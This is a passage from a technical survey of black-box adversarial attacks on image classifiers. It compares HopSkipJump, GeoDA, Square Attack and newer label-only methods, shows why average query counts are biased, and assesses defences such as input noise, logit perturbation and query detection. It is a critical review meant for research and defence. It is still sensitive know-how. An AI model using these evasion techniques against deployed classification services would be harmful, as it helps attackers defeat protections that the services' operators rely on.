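| 2 (Gaussian) | 1.39 | 0.56 | 2,700 | 20.45 | 2.47 |
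| 1.5 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 2,629 | 19.49 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.58 | 2,793 | 19.39 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.58 | 3,408 | 19.28 | 2.42 |

The CIFAR-10 figures can't be for pixel values from 0 to 1, since the largest changes exceed 1. If they are for pixel values from 0 to 255, the norm of 20.45 is about 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale used here.

The best heavy-tailed steps shortened the median perturbation by about 6% on both datasets but hardly affected the largest single change. The sum of the absolute changes fell more, by 20% on MNIST at α = 1 and 9% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, as expected for sparser perturbations.

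Longer searches explain little of the gain on MNIST. At α = 1.5, the attack took fewer steps than with Gaussian noise and still found smaller perturbations. At α = 0.5, it took 26% more steps than with Gaussian noise but did not improve on α = 1. On CIFAR-10, nearly every run reached the 5,000-step limit, so the results compare the types of noise only at that point, and Gaussian noise might have caught up later. The differences are small enough for chance variation to matter, but the tables give means and medians without any measure of it.

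Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that decision boundaries have some structure aligned with the pixel axes, so that changing a few pixels is less likely to restore the correct label than moving in an arbitrary direction. The evidence for this is indirect, as they acknowledge. Their MNIST classifier is a poor test case, because adversarial training on MNIST can lead a classifier to threshold each pixel value, as Ford and colleagues found, and such thresholds are aligned with the pixel axes by construction. Clipping could also contribute, because it cancels a large change to a black pixel half of the time, and a step that changes nothing cannot restore the correct label. A direct test would draw the same heavy-tailed amounts along random orthonormal directions instead of single pixels. If the gain remained, alignment with the pixel axes could not explain it.

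Heavy-tailed noise also helped in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019), but for a different reason. The attack used an evolution strategy, which mutates the current solution at random, and Cauchy draws worked better than Gaussian ones. The search variables had their best values at infinity, so occasional large jumps moved towards them faster. An advantage for heavy tails is therefore not by itself evidence about the shape of the decision boundary.

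### Finding the boundary's direction from labels

The Boundary Attack discards every step that restores the correct label, although such a step shows on which side of the boundary it landed. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use all the answers. From a point on the boundary, they send m probes in uniformly random directions u of length 1, and set φ to +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average

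(φ₁u₁ + … + φₘuₘ) / m

points roughly along the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, towards the errors. The formula has the same form as the gradient estimate from scores, with signs in place of slopes.

In the earlier example with two pixel values and the gradient (0.6, −0.2), the probes (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) both raise the margin, so both would return the correct label at the boundary. The estimate is (−1, 0), which is 18 degrees from the true normal, whereas exact slopes gave the gradient without error.

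Using labels instead of scores makes the estimated direction surprisingly little worse in high dimensions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate the average squared cosine between the true direction and an estimate from the signs of m orthonormal probes. In n dimensions it is (2(m − 1)/π + 1)/n, compared with m/n for exact slopes. With 100 probes on CIFAR-10, the cosine is about 0.14 with labels and 0.18 with scores, so the squared cosine with labels at the boundary is almost two thirds of that with exact slopes. Since a two-sided slope takes two queries and a label takes one, labels give a slightly higher squared cosine per query.

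On CIFAR-10, a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.1 with the normal to the decision boundary about once in 70 million draws. About 48 labelled probes at the boundary are enough to estimate the normal with an average cosine of 0.1.

The main handicap of a label-only attacker is having to stay at the boundary. HopSkipJump repeats three operations:

- Binary search moves the current misclassified image to the boundary, which takes about 18 queries for CIFAR-10 and 26 for 224 by 224 images at the recommended precision.
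- The attack estimates the normal from 100 probes in the first round and 100√t in round t.
- It jumps along the estimate by the current distance divided by √t, and halves the jump until the new image has a wrong label.

Binary search stops slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, so more than half of the probes return a wrong label. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average φ value from each one, which also makes the estimate less noisy.

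The recommended probe length is the current distance divided by n. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 10, a probe of this length changes a typical pixel value by 0.00006, which rounding would erase. An attacker who has to upload image files therefore needs much larger probes, which are less accurate when the boundary is curved.

The table gives the median l2 norm after a given number of queries, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, both with ResNet classifiers.

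| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

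After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack was apparently no better than blind sampling, and its random walk gave an advantage only with more queries. Under the half-space model, which treats the decision boundary as flat, Gaussian noise of length 2.3 succeeds once in 1,000 draws if the median distance to the boundary is about 0.13, the smallest median that HopSkipJump reached.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the perturbation gradually becomes perpendicular to the decision boundary. At best, this guarantees that the perturbation is a local minimum in size. They suspect that targeted attacks, which start from an arbitrary image of the target class, can get stuck at a local minimum where the perturbation is larger than necessary.

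### Using the flatness of the boundary

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the boundary is flat, as in the half-space model. The normal at any boundary point is then also the direction of the shortest path from the original image to the boundary. The attack estimates the normal at one boundary point, then searches from the original image in that direction until the label changes. This gives a closer boundary point, where the attack repeats the procedure.

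If the probes are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, their signed average tends towards a multiple of Σw, where w is the normal to the decision boundary. This is a multiple of w itself when the noise is independent across pixels and has the same variance in each. An attacker who expects w to consist mainly of low frequencies, or to resemble the gradient of a surrogate model, can build this into Σ. The noise level has to suit the boundary point. If it is too low, every probe stays on the misclassified side, where binary search left the image, and if it is too high, the noise alone makes the classifier err.

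Early estimates can be rough, because later rounds correct them. The error of an estimate from N queries shrinks as 1/√N, and each further round reduces its effect on the final result by a factor λ, which depends on the curvature. For a fixed number of queries, the total error is smallest when each round uses λ^(−2/3) times as many queries as the one before. Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 after trials on ten images, so each round uses about 41% more queries than the last. If the first round uses 70 queries, ten rounds use about 5,000 in total.

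With unlimited queries, GeoDA converges to the smallest l2 perturbation if the boundary's radius of curvature is greater than r. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires a far stronger condition, but it concerns long random perturbations rather than the search for the smallest one.

The table gives median l2 norms for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 350 ImageNet images.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
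|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

HopSkipJump's perturbations are about 50% to 120% longer in this test than in its own paper, on the same kind of classifier, so figures from different papers can't be used to rank attacks reliably. Within this test, low-frequency noise helped most when queries were few. After 20,000 queries, the attack could estimate the normal to the decision boundary well enough without it.

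### Learning the sampling distribution during the attack

An attacker can also adjust the noise to the steps that have worked so far. The Evolutionary Attack of Dong and colleagues does this for face recognition. It keeps a separate variance c for each coordinate, and after every accepted step z updates

p ← 0.99p + 0.14z/σ and c ← 0.999c + 0.001p²,

where σ is the overall step size and p is a running record of accepted steps. Coordinates whose accepted changes keep pointing the same way build up a large p and get more variance. At each step, the attack changes only a twentieth of the coordinates, and it favours those with high variance. It draws the noise on a grid of 45 by 45 points with three colours, enlarges it smoothly to the image size of 112 by 112, and adds a small move towards the original.

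In Dong and colleagues' tests on one face recogniser, the mean squared change per pixel value after 10,000 queries was 0.00026 with fixed variances and 0.00024 with learned ones. Changing only some of the coordinates reduced it to 0.00020 when they were chosen with equal probability, and to 0.00017 when they were chosen by learned variance. The complete attack reached 0.000034 in the main experiment, apparently because its coarse grid made the noise smooth, which helped much more than learning the variances.

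Against the same recogniser, the root-mean-square length of the perturbations after 5,000 queries was 1.8 for the complete attack and 18.7 for the Boundary Attack. After 100,000 queries, the lengths were 0.70 and 0.85, so most of the benefit is in speed. On a Tencent face-verification service, with ten pairs of faces and 10,000 queries per pair, the Evolutionary Attack left a typical change of 0.05 per pixel value, compared with 0.13 for the Boundary Attack.

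Separate variances can't represent that two pixels should change together. Full covariance adaptation can, but it must store a number for every pair of coordinates. *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) uses covariance adaptation with labels only and adds jumps to escape poor local solutions. It found smaller perturbations than earlier methods on images that were difficult for those methods.

### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

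Many recent attacks search for the direction from the original image in which the label changes at the shortest distance. To test a slightly altered direction, the attacker queries the point at the current distance along it. If the label is wrong, the boundary in that direction is at least as close.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues add momentum to this search. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the gradient slightly ahead of its current position, in the direction it has recently been moving. PARS-OPT also uses gradients from surrogate models. They compared both with 13 earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives mean l2 norms for some of the untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin, a vision transformer.

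| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 42.66 | 10.84 | 49.24 | 15.74 |
| Biased Boundary Attack, one surrogate | 28.44 | 14.19 | 29.37 | 14.08 |
| Sign-OPT (direction search without momentum) | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
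| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA (HopSkipJump in a subspace) | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT in a subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum helped on Swin but not on Inception-v4, where Sign-OPT did slightly better after 10,000 queries. The choice of probe directions made a larger difference. Drawing them from a subspace of 9,408 dimensions cut the size of ARS-OPT's perturbations by more than half on Inception-v4 and by 45% on Swin after 10,000 queries. QEBA, an attack from 2020 that also uses a subspace, beat ARS-OPT on Inception-v4.

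PARS-OPT had the best untargeted results, but the attacker needs good surrogates. For targeted attacks, ARS-OPT in the subspace was best without surrogates, with mean norms of 7.38 on Inception-v4 and 3.79 on Swin after 20,000 queries. Surrogates made more difference against a version of CLIP. With 10,000 queries and an l2 limit of √(0.001n), the success rate was 19.4% for Sign-OPT, 30.7% for ARS-OPT and 78.8% for PARS-OPT with two surrogates.

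When the limit is on the largest change to any pixel value, the leading methods search over the signs of the changes instead of estimating the normal to the decision boundary. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found that gradient estimation was better for minimising a perturbation, while random search was better under a fixed limit of this kind. They also adapted attacks to services that return scores for only the top few classes. These attacks still did worse than the best label-only ones, so an attacker with partial scores may do better to use only the predicted label.

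RayS starts by raising every pixel value equally. It then flips the signs in half of the image, then in quarters and so on, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. ADBA saves queries by comparing two candidate flips with each other instead of measuring the distance for each. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* presents DPAttack, which starts from a perturbation drawn to match the frequencies in the image. This start reaches the boundary of ResNet-50 at an average maximum change of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's start. DPAttack then flips each connected run of equal signs as a unit, which reduces the number of unknown signs from about 150,000 to between 6,000 and 20,000, depending on the block size. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and commercial services, DPAttack outperformed the earlier label-only attacks, especially with few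 queries.

Targeted attacks still need a picture that the classifier already assigns to the target class. *GuidedRay* (September 2026) assumes that the attacker has one or more such pictures and uses them to search for directions, without a surrogate model.

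## Perturbation size, query budget and defences

An attack's success rate depends on the limits set on perturbation size and number of queries. Most score-based attacks fix the size and are measured by how many queries they need to change the label, while most label-only attacks fix the number of queries and are measured by how small a perturbation they reach. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 29 query attacks and 30 attacks that use only surrogate models, writes these goals as two different optimisation problems.

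The median perturbation found by a smallest-perturbation attack can be converted into a success rate at a fixed size limit. HopSkipJump's median perturbation on CIFAR-10 had an l2 norm of 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 5,000, so its success rate would be 50% with a limit of 0.56 and 1,000 queries, or with a limit of 0.21 and 5,000 queries. A fixed-size attack's success rate can't be converted into a smallest perturbation, because the attack stops at its first success. If Square Attack succeeds at an l2 norm of 5, the result doesn't show whether 4 would have been enough. Andriushchenko and colleagues left most smallest-perturbation attacks out of their comparison because these need many more queries.

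Even among attacks with the same goal, the ranking can change as the query budget grows. On Inception-v4, GeoDA's perturbations were less than half as long as those of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries, but slightly longer after 10,000.

### What more queries buy, and what a larger limit buys

A larger perturbation usually helps blind sampling far more than extra queries, because the chance of success falls off with the steep tail of the bell curve. For the four example images, at boundary distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average success rate is 23% with noise at s = 0.05 and 100 queries per image. Using 100 times as many queries raises it to 32%, while doubling the noise instead raises it to 51%.

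Gradient estimation is less sensitive to perturbation size than blind sampling. At a size where blind sampling needs 31,600 queries, making the perturbation 10% shorter multiplies that number by about seven, but increases the number gradient estimation needs by only 23%.

When a classifier resists attack well, perturbation size can matter much more than the number of queries. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested TREMBA, which trains a perturbation generator on surrogate models and then uses about 4,000 queries to search the generator's inputs. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, TREMBA succeeded on 3.6% of images at ε = 4/255. Quadrupling the number of queries raised this to 5.2%, while quadrupling ε instead raised it to 32.7%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, TREMBA already succeeded on 89.6% of images at ε = 4/255, which left little room for either change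 to help.

The size limit also affects how attacks compare. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier that had been adversarially trained against perturbations with a limit on the change to any one pixel, but they limited the l2 norm instead. The table gives the share of test images that the classifier still classified correctly, with a budget of 10,000 queries for the black-box attacks.

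| Attack | l2 limit 2.0 | l2 limit 2.5 | l2 limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Bandit method | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| PGD with 100 random starts (white-box) | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |

At a limit of 2.0, the bandit method looks barely better than SimBA and much worse than PGD. At 2.5, it is much better than SimBA and slightly better than PGD. SignHunter, which searches for the sign of each pixel's change, hardly improves when the limit rises. It spreads the perturbation evenly, so a limit of 2.5 allows only about 0.09 per pixel. If this classifier thresholds its pixel values, as Ford and colleagues found for one with similar training, it may erase changes that small.

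### The bias in average query counts

Many papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which makes an attack that fails on the hard images seem to need fewer queries than one that succeeds on them. The results of Andriushchenko and colleagues for untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with a budget of 10,000 queries, are an example.

| Attack | Limit | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Median queries, successes only |
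|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | ε = 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| SignHunter | ε = 0.05 | 99.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Bandit method | ε = 0.05 | 96.6% | 957 | 218 |
| Square Attack | l2 norm 5 | 92.9% | 1,100 | 385 |
| Bandit method | l2 norm 5 | 90.2% | 1,486 | 660 |
| SimBA, cosine waves | l2 norm 5 | 64.5% | 651 | 564 |

Under the l2 limit, SimBA has by far the lowest mean number of queries, but it fails on more than a third of the images. On the images where all three l2 attacks succeed, Square Attack averages 352 queries and SimBA 647. Square Attack's overall mean is 1,100 because it also succeeds on harder images. If the other two attacks succeeded on every image that SimBA did, Square Attack's remaining successes averaged about 2,800 queries.

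Comparing attacks on their shared successes removes this bias but introduces another by discarding images on which only some of the attacks succeed. A censored mean includes these images by counting each failure as the full budget. The l2 version of Square Attack then averages about 1,730 queries, the bandit method 2,320 and SimBA 3,970, which matches their order by success rate. But a censored mean depends on the budget. If SimBA's budget were 20,000 queries and it succeeded on no more images, its mean would rise to about 7,500. The number of queries needed for a failed image is unknown and may be infinite.

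A median over all images avoids this problem if the attack solves more than half of them, because the median doesn't depend on how far above it the failures lie. The medians in the table cover only successes, but combined with the success rates they give two points on each attack's curve of success against queries. Square Attack with the l2 limit solved 46% of the images within 385 queries and 93% within 10,000. SimBA solved 32% within 564 queries and 65% within 10,000. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median with a limit on the maximum change was one query, so the random stripes it starts from were enough for about half of the images.

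The bias is even worse when researchers measure a defence. Javeri and colleagues tested the l2 version of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. Their defence cut the success rate from 87.8% to 4.2%, but the mean number of queries over successes also fell, from 466 to 21, because the attack now succeeded only on the easiest images. The censored mean, which counts each failure as 1,000 queries, correctly rose from 532 to 959.

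### Comparing attacks with the same knowledge

Suya and colleagues found that some papers compare a new attack with older attacks that had less knowledge. When they gave one of these older attacks the surrogate models that the new attack already used, the new attack was no longer better. They also warn against pooling published results from incompatible settings, and against relying on a single success rate, which hides how much success varies between images and between tasks. For attacks that prepare perturbations on surrogates, they recommend comparing results after equal running time instead of equal numbers of iterations, because some attacks can run many more iterations in the same time.

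BlackboxBench avoids the pooling problem by running the attacks in common software, with 1,618 evaluations of query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, MCG ranked first among the score-based attacks, closely followed by PRGF, and CISA ranked first among the label-only attacks. All three use surrogate models, so an overall ranking partly reflects the extra knowledge that surrogates provide. Among attacks that use random search without surrogates, Square Attack was the best with scores and RayS with labels only.

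Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the choice of test images matters. They drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image per class in each set, and found that one such set was varied enough to give reliable results. Images far from the decision boundary needed more queries with every kind of query attack, as the half-space model predicts. A ConvNeXt and a vision transformer withstood these attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to smoother boundaries.

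### Adversarially trained classifiers

Most of the low query counts in this field were measured on classifiers with standard training. Adversarial training tends to move the decision boundary away from the image, so an attack has to find a larger perturbation, and for many images no successful perturbation exists within the size limit.

Djilani and colleagues measured this on 5,000 ImageNet images with untargeted attacks and ε = 4/255. Square Attack and SignFlip had a budget of 1,000 queries per image. SignFlip is a label-only attack that flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel changes. The table also gives the success rate of AutoAttack, which has full access to the classifier.

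| Classifier | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, with pre-training and heavy data augmentation | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Swin-L, with pre-training and heavy data augmentation | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

According to the paper's summary, Square Attack succeeded on 79% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50, and standard adversarial training cut this by about four fifths, to 16%. The 79% is less certain than the 16%, because another passage gives it for a run at 16/255 with twice the queries. More elaborate training roughly halved the success rate again, and using a larger classifier with such training made little difference.

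In the table, models that resist white-box attacks also resist query attacks fairly well, but Square Attack can overstate a model's robustness. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about 28% more of the images than Square Attack did. Those examples exist within the size limit, but Square Attack did not find them in 1,000 queries.

With enough queries, a black-box attack can nearly match or even beat the best white-box attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image, with 20,000 queries each time, on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier at ε = 0.3. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% under the best white-box attack known then. On a second robust classifier, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, beating the white-box record of 93.33%. This took up to a million queries per image,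 which is much more practical for a researcher testing their own model than for an attacker who pays for each query.

Moderate increases in the query budget may achieve little against robust classifiers. Tariolle and Yger found in 2026 that images split into very easy and hopeless ones on two such classifiers, so the success rate rises early and then stays almost flat as the number of queries grows.

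Surrogates help only if they resemble the target. BASES, which combines ten surrogate models and uses the target's answers to adjust their weights, succeeded on 1.3% of images against Swin-L. Using adversarially trained surrogates raised this to 12.6%, more than Square Attack achieved, but cut success against an ordinary ResNet-50 from 81% to 18%. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained could easily pick the wrong surrogates.

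### Random noise added by the defender

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and makes classifiers less accurate on unperturbed images. Another defence takes less computation because it leaves the classifier unchanged and only makes its answers less useful to an attacker searching for adversarial examples. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. The adversarial examples mostly remain, but the attacker needs more queries to find them.

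The effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise level, ν, to the attacker's probe size, h. Suppose the attacker estimates a slope from a probe u, and the defender adds the noise νv₁ to one query and νv₂ to the other:

D = [f(x + hu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / h.

If the margin is linear near the image, with gradient g, this equals

D = g · u + (ν/h) × g · (v₁ − v₂).

The first term is the true slope and the second is a random error. For Gaussian probes, the error is typically √2 × ν/h times as large as the slope. When the noise ν equals the probe size h, the error is 1.4 times as large as the slope, and the attacker needs about three times as many probes as without noise to estimate the gradient equally well. With ν = 0.02 and h = 0.001, the error is 28 times as large as the slope, and the attacker needs about 800 times as many probes.

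The experiments also show NES failing more often when the noise ν is large relative to the probe size h. With ν and h both 0.01, NES succeeded on almevery CIFAR-10 image within 10,000 queries. With ν = 0.02 and h = 0.001, it failed on 48% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of ImageNet images. An attacker can use larger probes to counter the noise, and Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated how well slight noise protects a classifier because it overlooked this. But larger probes also increase the curvature error. On ImageNet, raising h from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

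The defender's noise causes random search to make wrong decisions about which changes to keep. If an image's margin falls steadily from 0.5 to zero over a distance of 0.2, then at ν = 0.02 the difference between two scores has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A change that lowers the margin by 0.02 will then appear to raise it 39% of the time.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) points out that slight noise also disturbs label-only attacks, because they stay close to the decision boundary. Under the half-space model, noise at ν = 0.02 flips the label of an image at distance 0.01 from the boundary 31% of the time, but practically never flips one at distance 0.2. The noise therefore makes labels unreliable for an attacker at the boundary without most ordinary users noticing.

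#### Averaging repeated queries

An attacker can reduce random error in the scores by sending each image M times and averaging the results. This divides the error by √M but requires M times as many queries. For gradient estimation with a fixed query budget, repetition gains nothing in the linear model, because new probes average out the noise just as well and also explore new directions.

In tests at ν = 0.02 with a total of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers barely changed NES's failure rate on ImageNet, which was 78% with averaging and 76% without. On CIFAR-10, averaging reduced the failure rate only from 48% to 44%. With ten times the budget, NES still failed on 69% of ImageNet images.

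Averaging helps random search more, because each decision depends on a single comparison. In the example above, averaging ten answers per image cut the share of wrong decisions from 39% to 19%. For Square Attack with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, it cut the failure rate from 35% to 17% on ImageNet and from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10. Most of the ImageNet gain came from the first five answers. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, which is true for NES but understates the effect for Square Attack.

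#### The cost in accuracy

The defender can't raise ν freely, because noise also changes the labels of ordinary images near the boundary. Fine-tuning the classifier on noisy images lets it tolerate stronger noise, and the defender can combine the noise with adversarial training. The next table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries. Qin and colleagues tuned the probe size and the number of averaged answers to favour the attacker.

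| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Square Attack succeeds | NES succeeds | Bandit method succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0% | 90% | 76% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning and input noise, ν = 0.05 | 71.2% | 85% | 58% | 40% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 84% | 28% | 58% |
| Adversarial training and input noise, ν = 0.05 | 58.2% | 61% | 14% | 19% |

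Input noise lowers accuracy by about two percentage points and stops half of the bandit attacks but only a tenth of the Square Attacks. Combining it with adversarial training protects best but lowers accuracy by almost 17 points. Judging such a defence only by its effect on gradient estimation would greatly overstate its strength.

### Changing the scores

A defender can also add Gaussian noise to the logits. This makes the attacker's comparisons between scores less reliable, and it can change the label when the top two logits are close. The noise added to the logits has the same scale for every query, whereas the effect of input noise on the scores depends on the input.

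For each query, the gradient confusion method of Javeri and colleagues, from October 2026, computes the true gradient of the margin and then searches for altered probabilities that should lead an attacker to estimate a gradient direction as far as possible from the true one. The method keeps the top label unchanged and limits the total change in the probabilities. It uses no randomness, so an attacker can't recover the original scores by repeating a query and averaging the answers.

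Javeri and colleagues compared several defences on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 1,000 queries per image, an l2 limit of 1 and a maximum change of 0.05. AAA, an earlier method, reshapes the scores to mislead attackers, and random logit scaling multiplies all the logits by a random factor.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Square Attack, l2 | Square Attack, maximum change | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
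| None | – | 87.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 1% | 24.9% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Logit noise, standard deviation 1 | 0.6% | 21.0% | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random logit scaling | 0% | 12.8% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| AAA | 0.1% | 9.8% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 4.2% | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Gradient confusion did best against all three attacks here, but AAA did better against Square Attack with a limit on the maximum change on a vision transformer for ImageNet. The attack succeeded on 26.7% of images against AAA, compared with 33.8% against gradient confusion. Logit noise did poorly on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, Square Attack still succeeded on 83.5% of images, and the defence reduced accuracy by 1.7%.

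Javeri and colleagues explain the effect by the angle between the true gradient and the one the attacker sees. For small Gaussian steps, the share of wrong keep-or-reject decisions is about the angle divided by 180 degrees. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25 to 28 degrees, which corresponds to roughly 15% wrong decisions. AAA's average angle soon fell to 8 to 10 degrees. However, a step in a direction 27 degrees off still makes 89% of the progress of a step along the true gradient, so the angle alone can't easily explain a fall in success from 88% to 4%. They acknowledge that their measurements don't establish the cause.

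On the vision transformer, they also tried two versions of Square Attack adapted to the defences. The more successful version for each defence reached 30.1% against gradient confusion, 36.2% against random logit scaling and 40.5% against AAA. Attackers may find better adaptations, since the method is only weeks old.

The defence makes confidence scores less accurate. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes in the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. The same total was 0.11 for input noise and 0.26 for logit noise. This would affect customers who send low-confidence predictions to human reviewers, even though the labels stay correct. Classification also takes about 15% longer.

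### Detecting similar queries

The defences above make each answer less useful. A service can instead look for the attack itself, because the successive images in a search resemble one another much more than ordinary customers' images do. Qin and colleagues describe two systems that flag queries too similar to earlier ones, and a third, AdvMind, that tries to infer the attacker's goal from the query history.

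This kind of detection applies to both score-based and label-only attacks, and it does not change the scores or labels of ordinary queries. The service has to store past queries and search them for each new one, which takes more storage and computation as the history grows. It also has to tolerate harmless repetition, such as when a customer uploads successive frames of a video, so a detector's false alarms matter as much as the number of attacks it catches.

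## How visible the perturbations are to people

A service can also have people look at the images it receives, for instance to review uncertain predictions. The attacker then cares whether a person can tell that the image was altered, whether the alteration looks suspicious, and whether the person can still name the object.

Almost anyone would see the grain that Gaussian noise at s = 0.1 adds to a photograph of a cat. Nobody would mistake the cat for something else, though, because the eye takes in many pixels at once and independent changes mostly cancel. Over a block of 10 by 10 pixels, the average brightness typically moves by only 0.01. Unlike the vertical stripes of Square Attack, which no ordinary camera produces, the grain may not even look suspicious, since camera sensors produce noise in low light (Dodge and Karam, 2017, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition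 Performance*).

If no person looks at the upload, the attacker can ignore the first two questions and use as much noise as the size limit allows.

### Measures that stand in for human judgement

Trials with people are slow, so most papers calculate visibility instead. The simplest measures are the maximum change ε and the l2 norm. A third, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), expresses the mean squared change in decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 1,

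PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared change).

For independent noise before clipping, the mean squared change is s², so the ratio is 20 × log₁₀(1/s). This is 26 decibels at s = 0.05 and 20 decibels at s = 0.1. A higher ratio means a smaller change, and doubling s lowers the ratio by 6 decibels.

PSNR carries the same information as the l2 norm but corrects for image size. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 5.5 has a PSNR of 20 decibels on a CIFAR-10 image and 37 on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Perturbations with the same l2 norm can therefore be glaring in one dataset and almost invisible in another.

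Sign noise needs fewer queries than uniform noise because it is stronger, but this also makes it easier to see. At ε = 8/255, sign noise has a PSNR of 30.1 decibels, compared with 34.8 for uniform noise.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images in small windows. For each window it combines the average brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σ₁₂ between the two versions:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

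The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by values near zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on this brightness scale. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. Identical images score 0.

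### Why perturbations of equal norm can look different

Independent noise with standard deviation s adds s² to the variance of an SSIM window and leaves the window's average brightness and its covariance with the original roughly unchanged. The shape of the noise distribution hardly affects these values, so Gaussian and uniform noise with the same s get nearly the same SSIM and, before clipping, the same PSNR. They also look similar, although Gaussian noise contains a few stronger specks.

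The image content under the noise matters much more. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.02 in a patch of sky and 0.2 in a patch of fur, noise at s = 0.05 lowers SSIM to about 0.40 in the sky but only to 0.97 in the fur, where the existing texture hides it.

Visibility also depends on how the changes are arranged across the image. Raising every pixel value by 0.05 gives the same ε, l2 norm and PSNR as sign noise at ε = 0.05. But if the sky has an average brightness of 0.5, its SSIM is 0.995 after the brightening and 0.40 after the sign noise. Smooth noise is more like the brightening, because it shifts whole regions together and adds little texture within an SSIM window. People may still notice smooth noise, since a broad coloured blotch on a face could be more conspicuous than fine grain.

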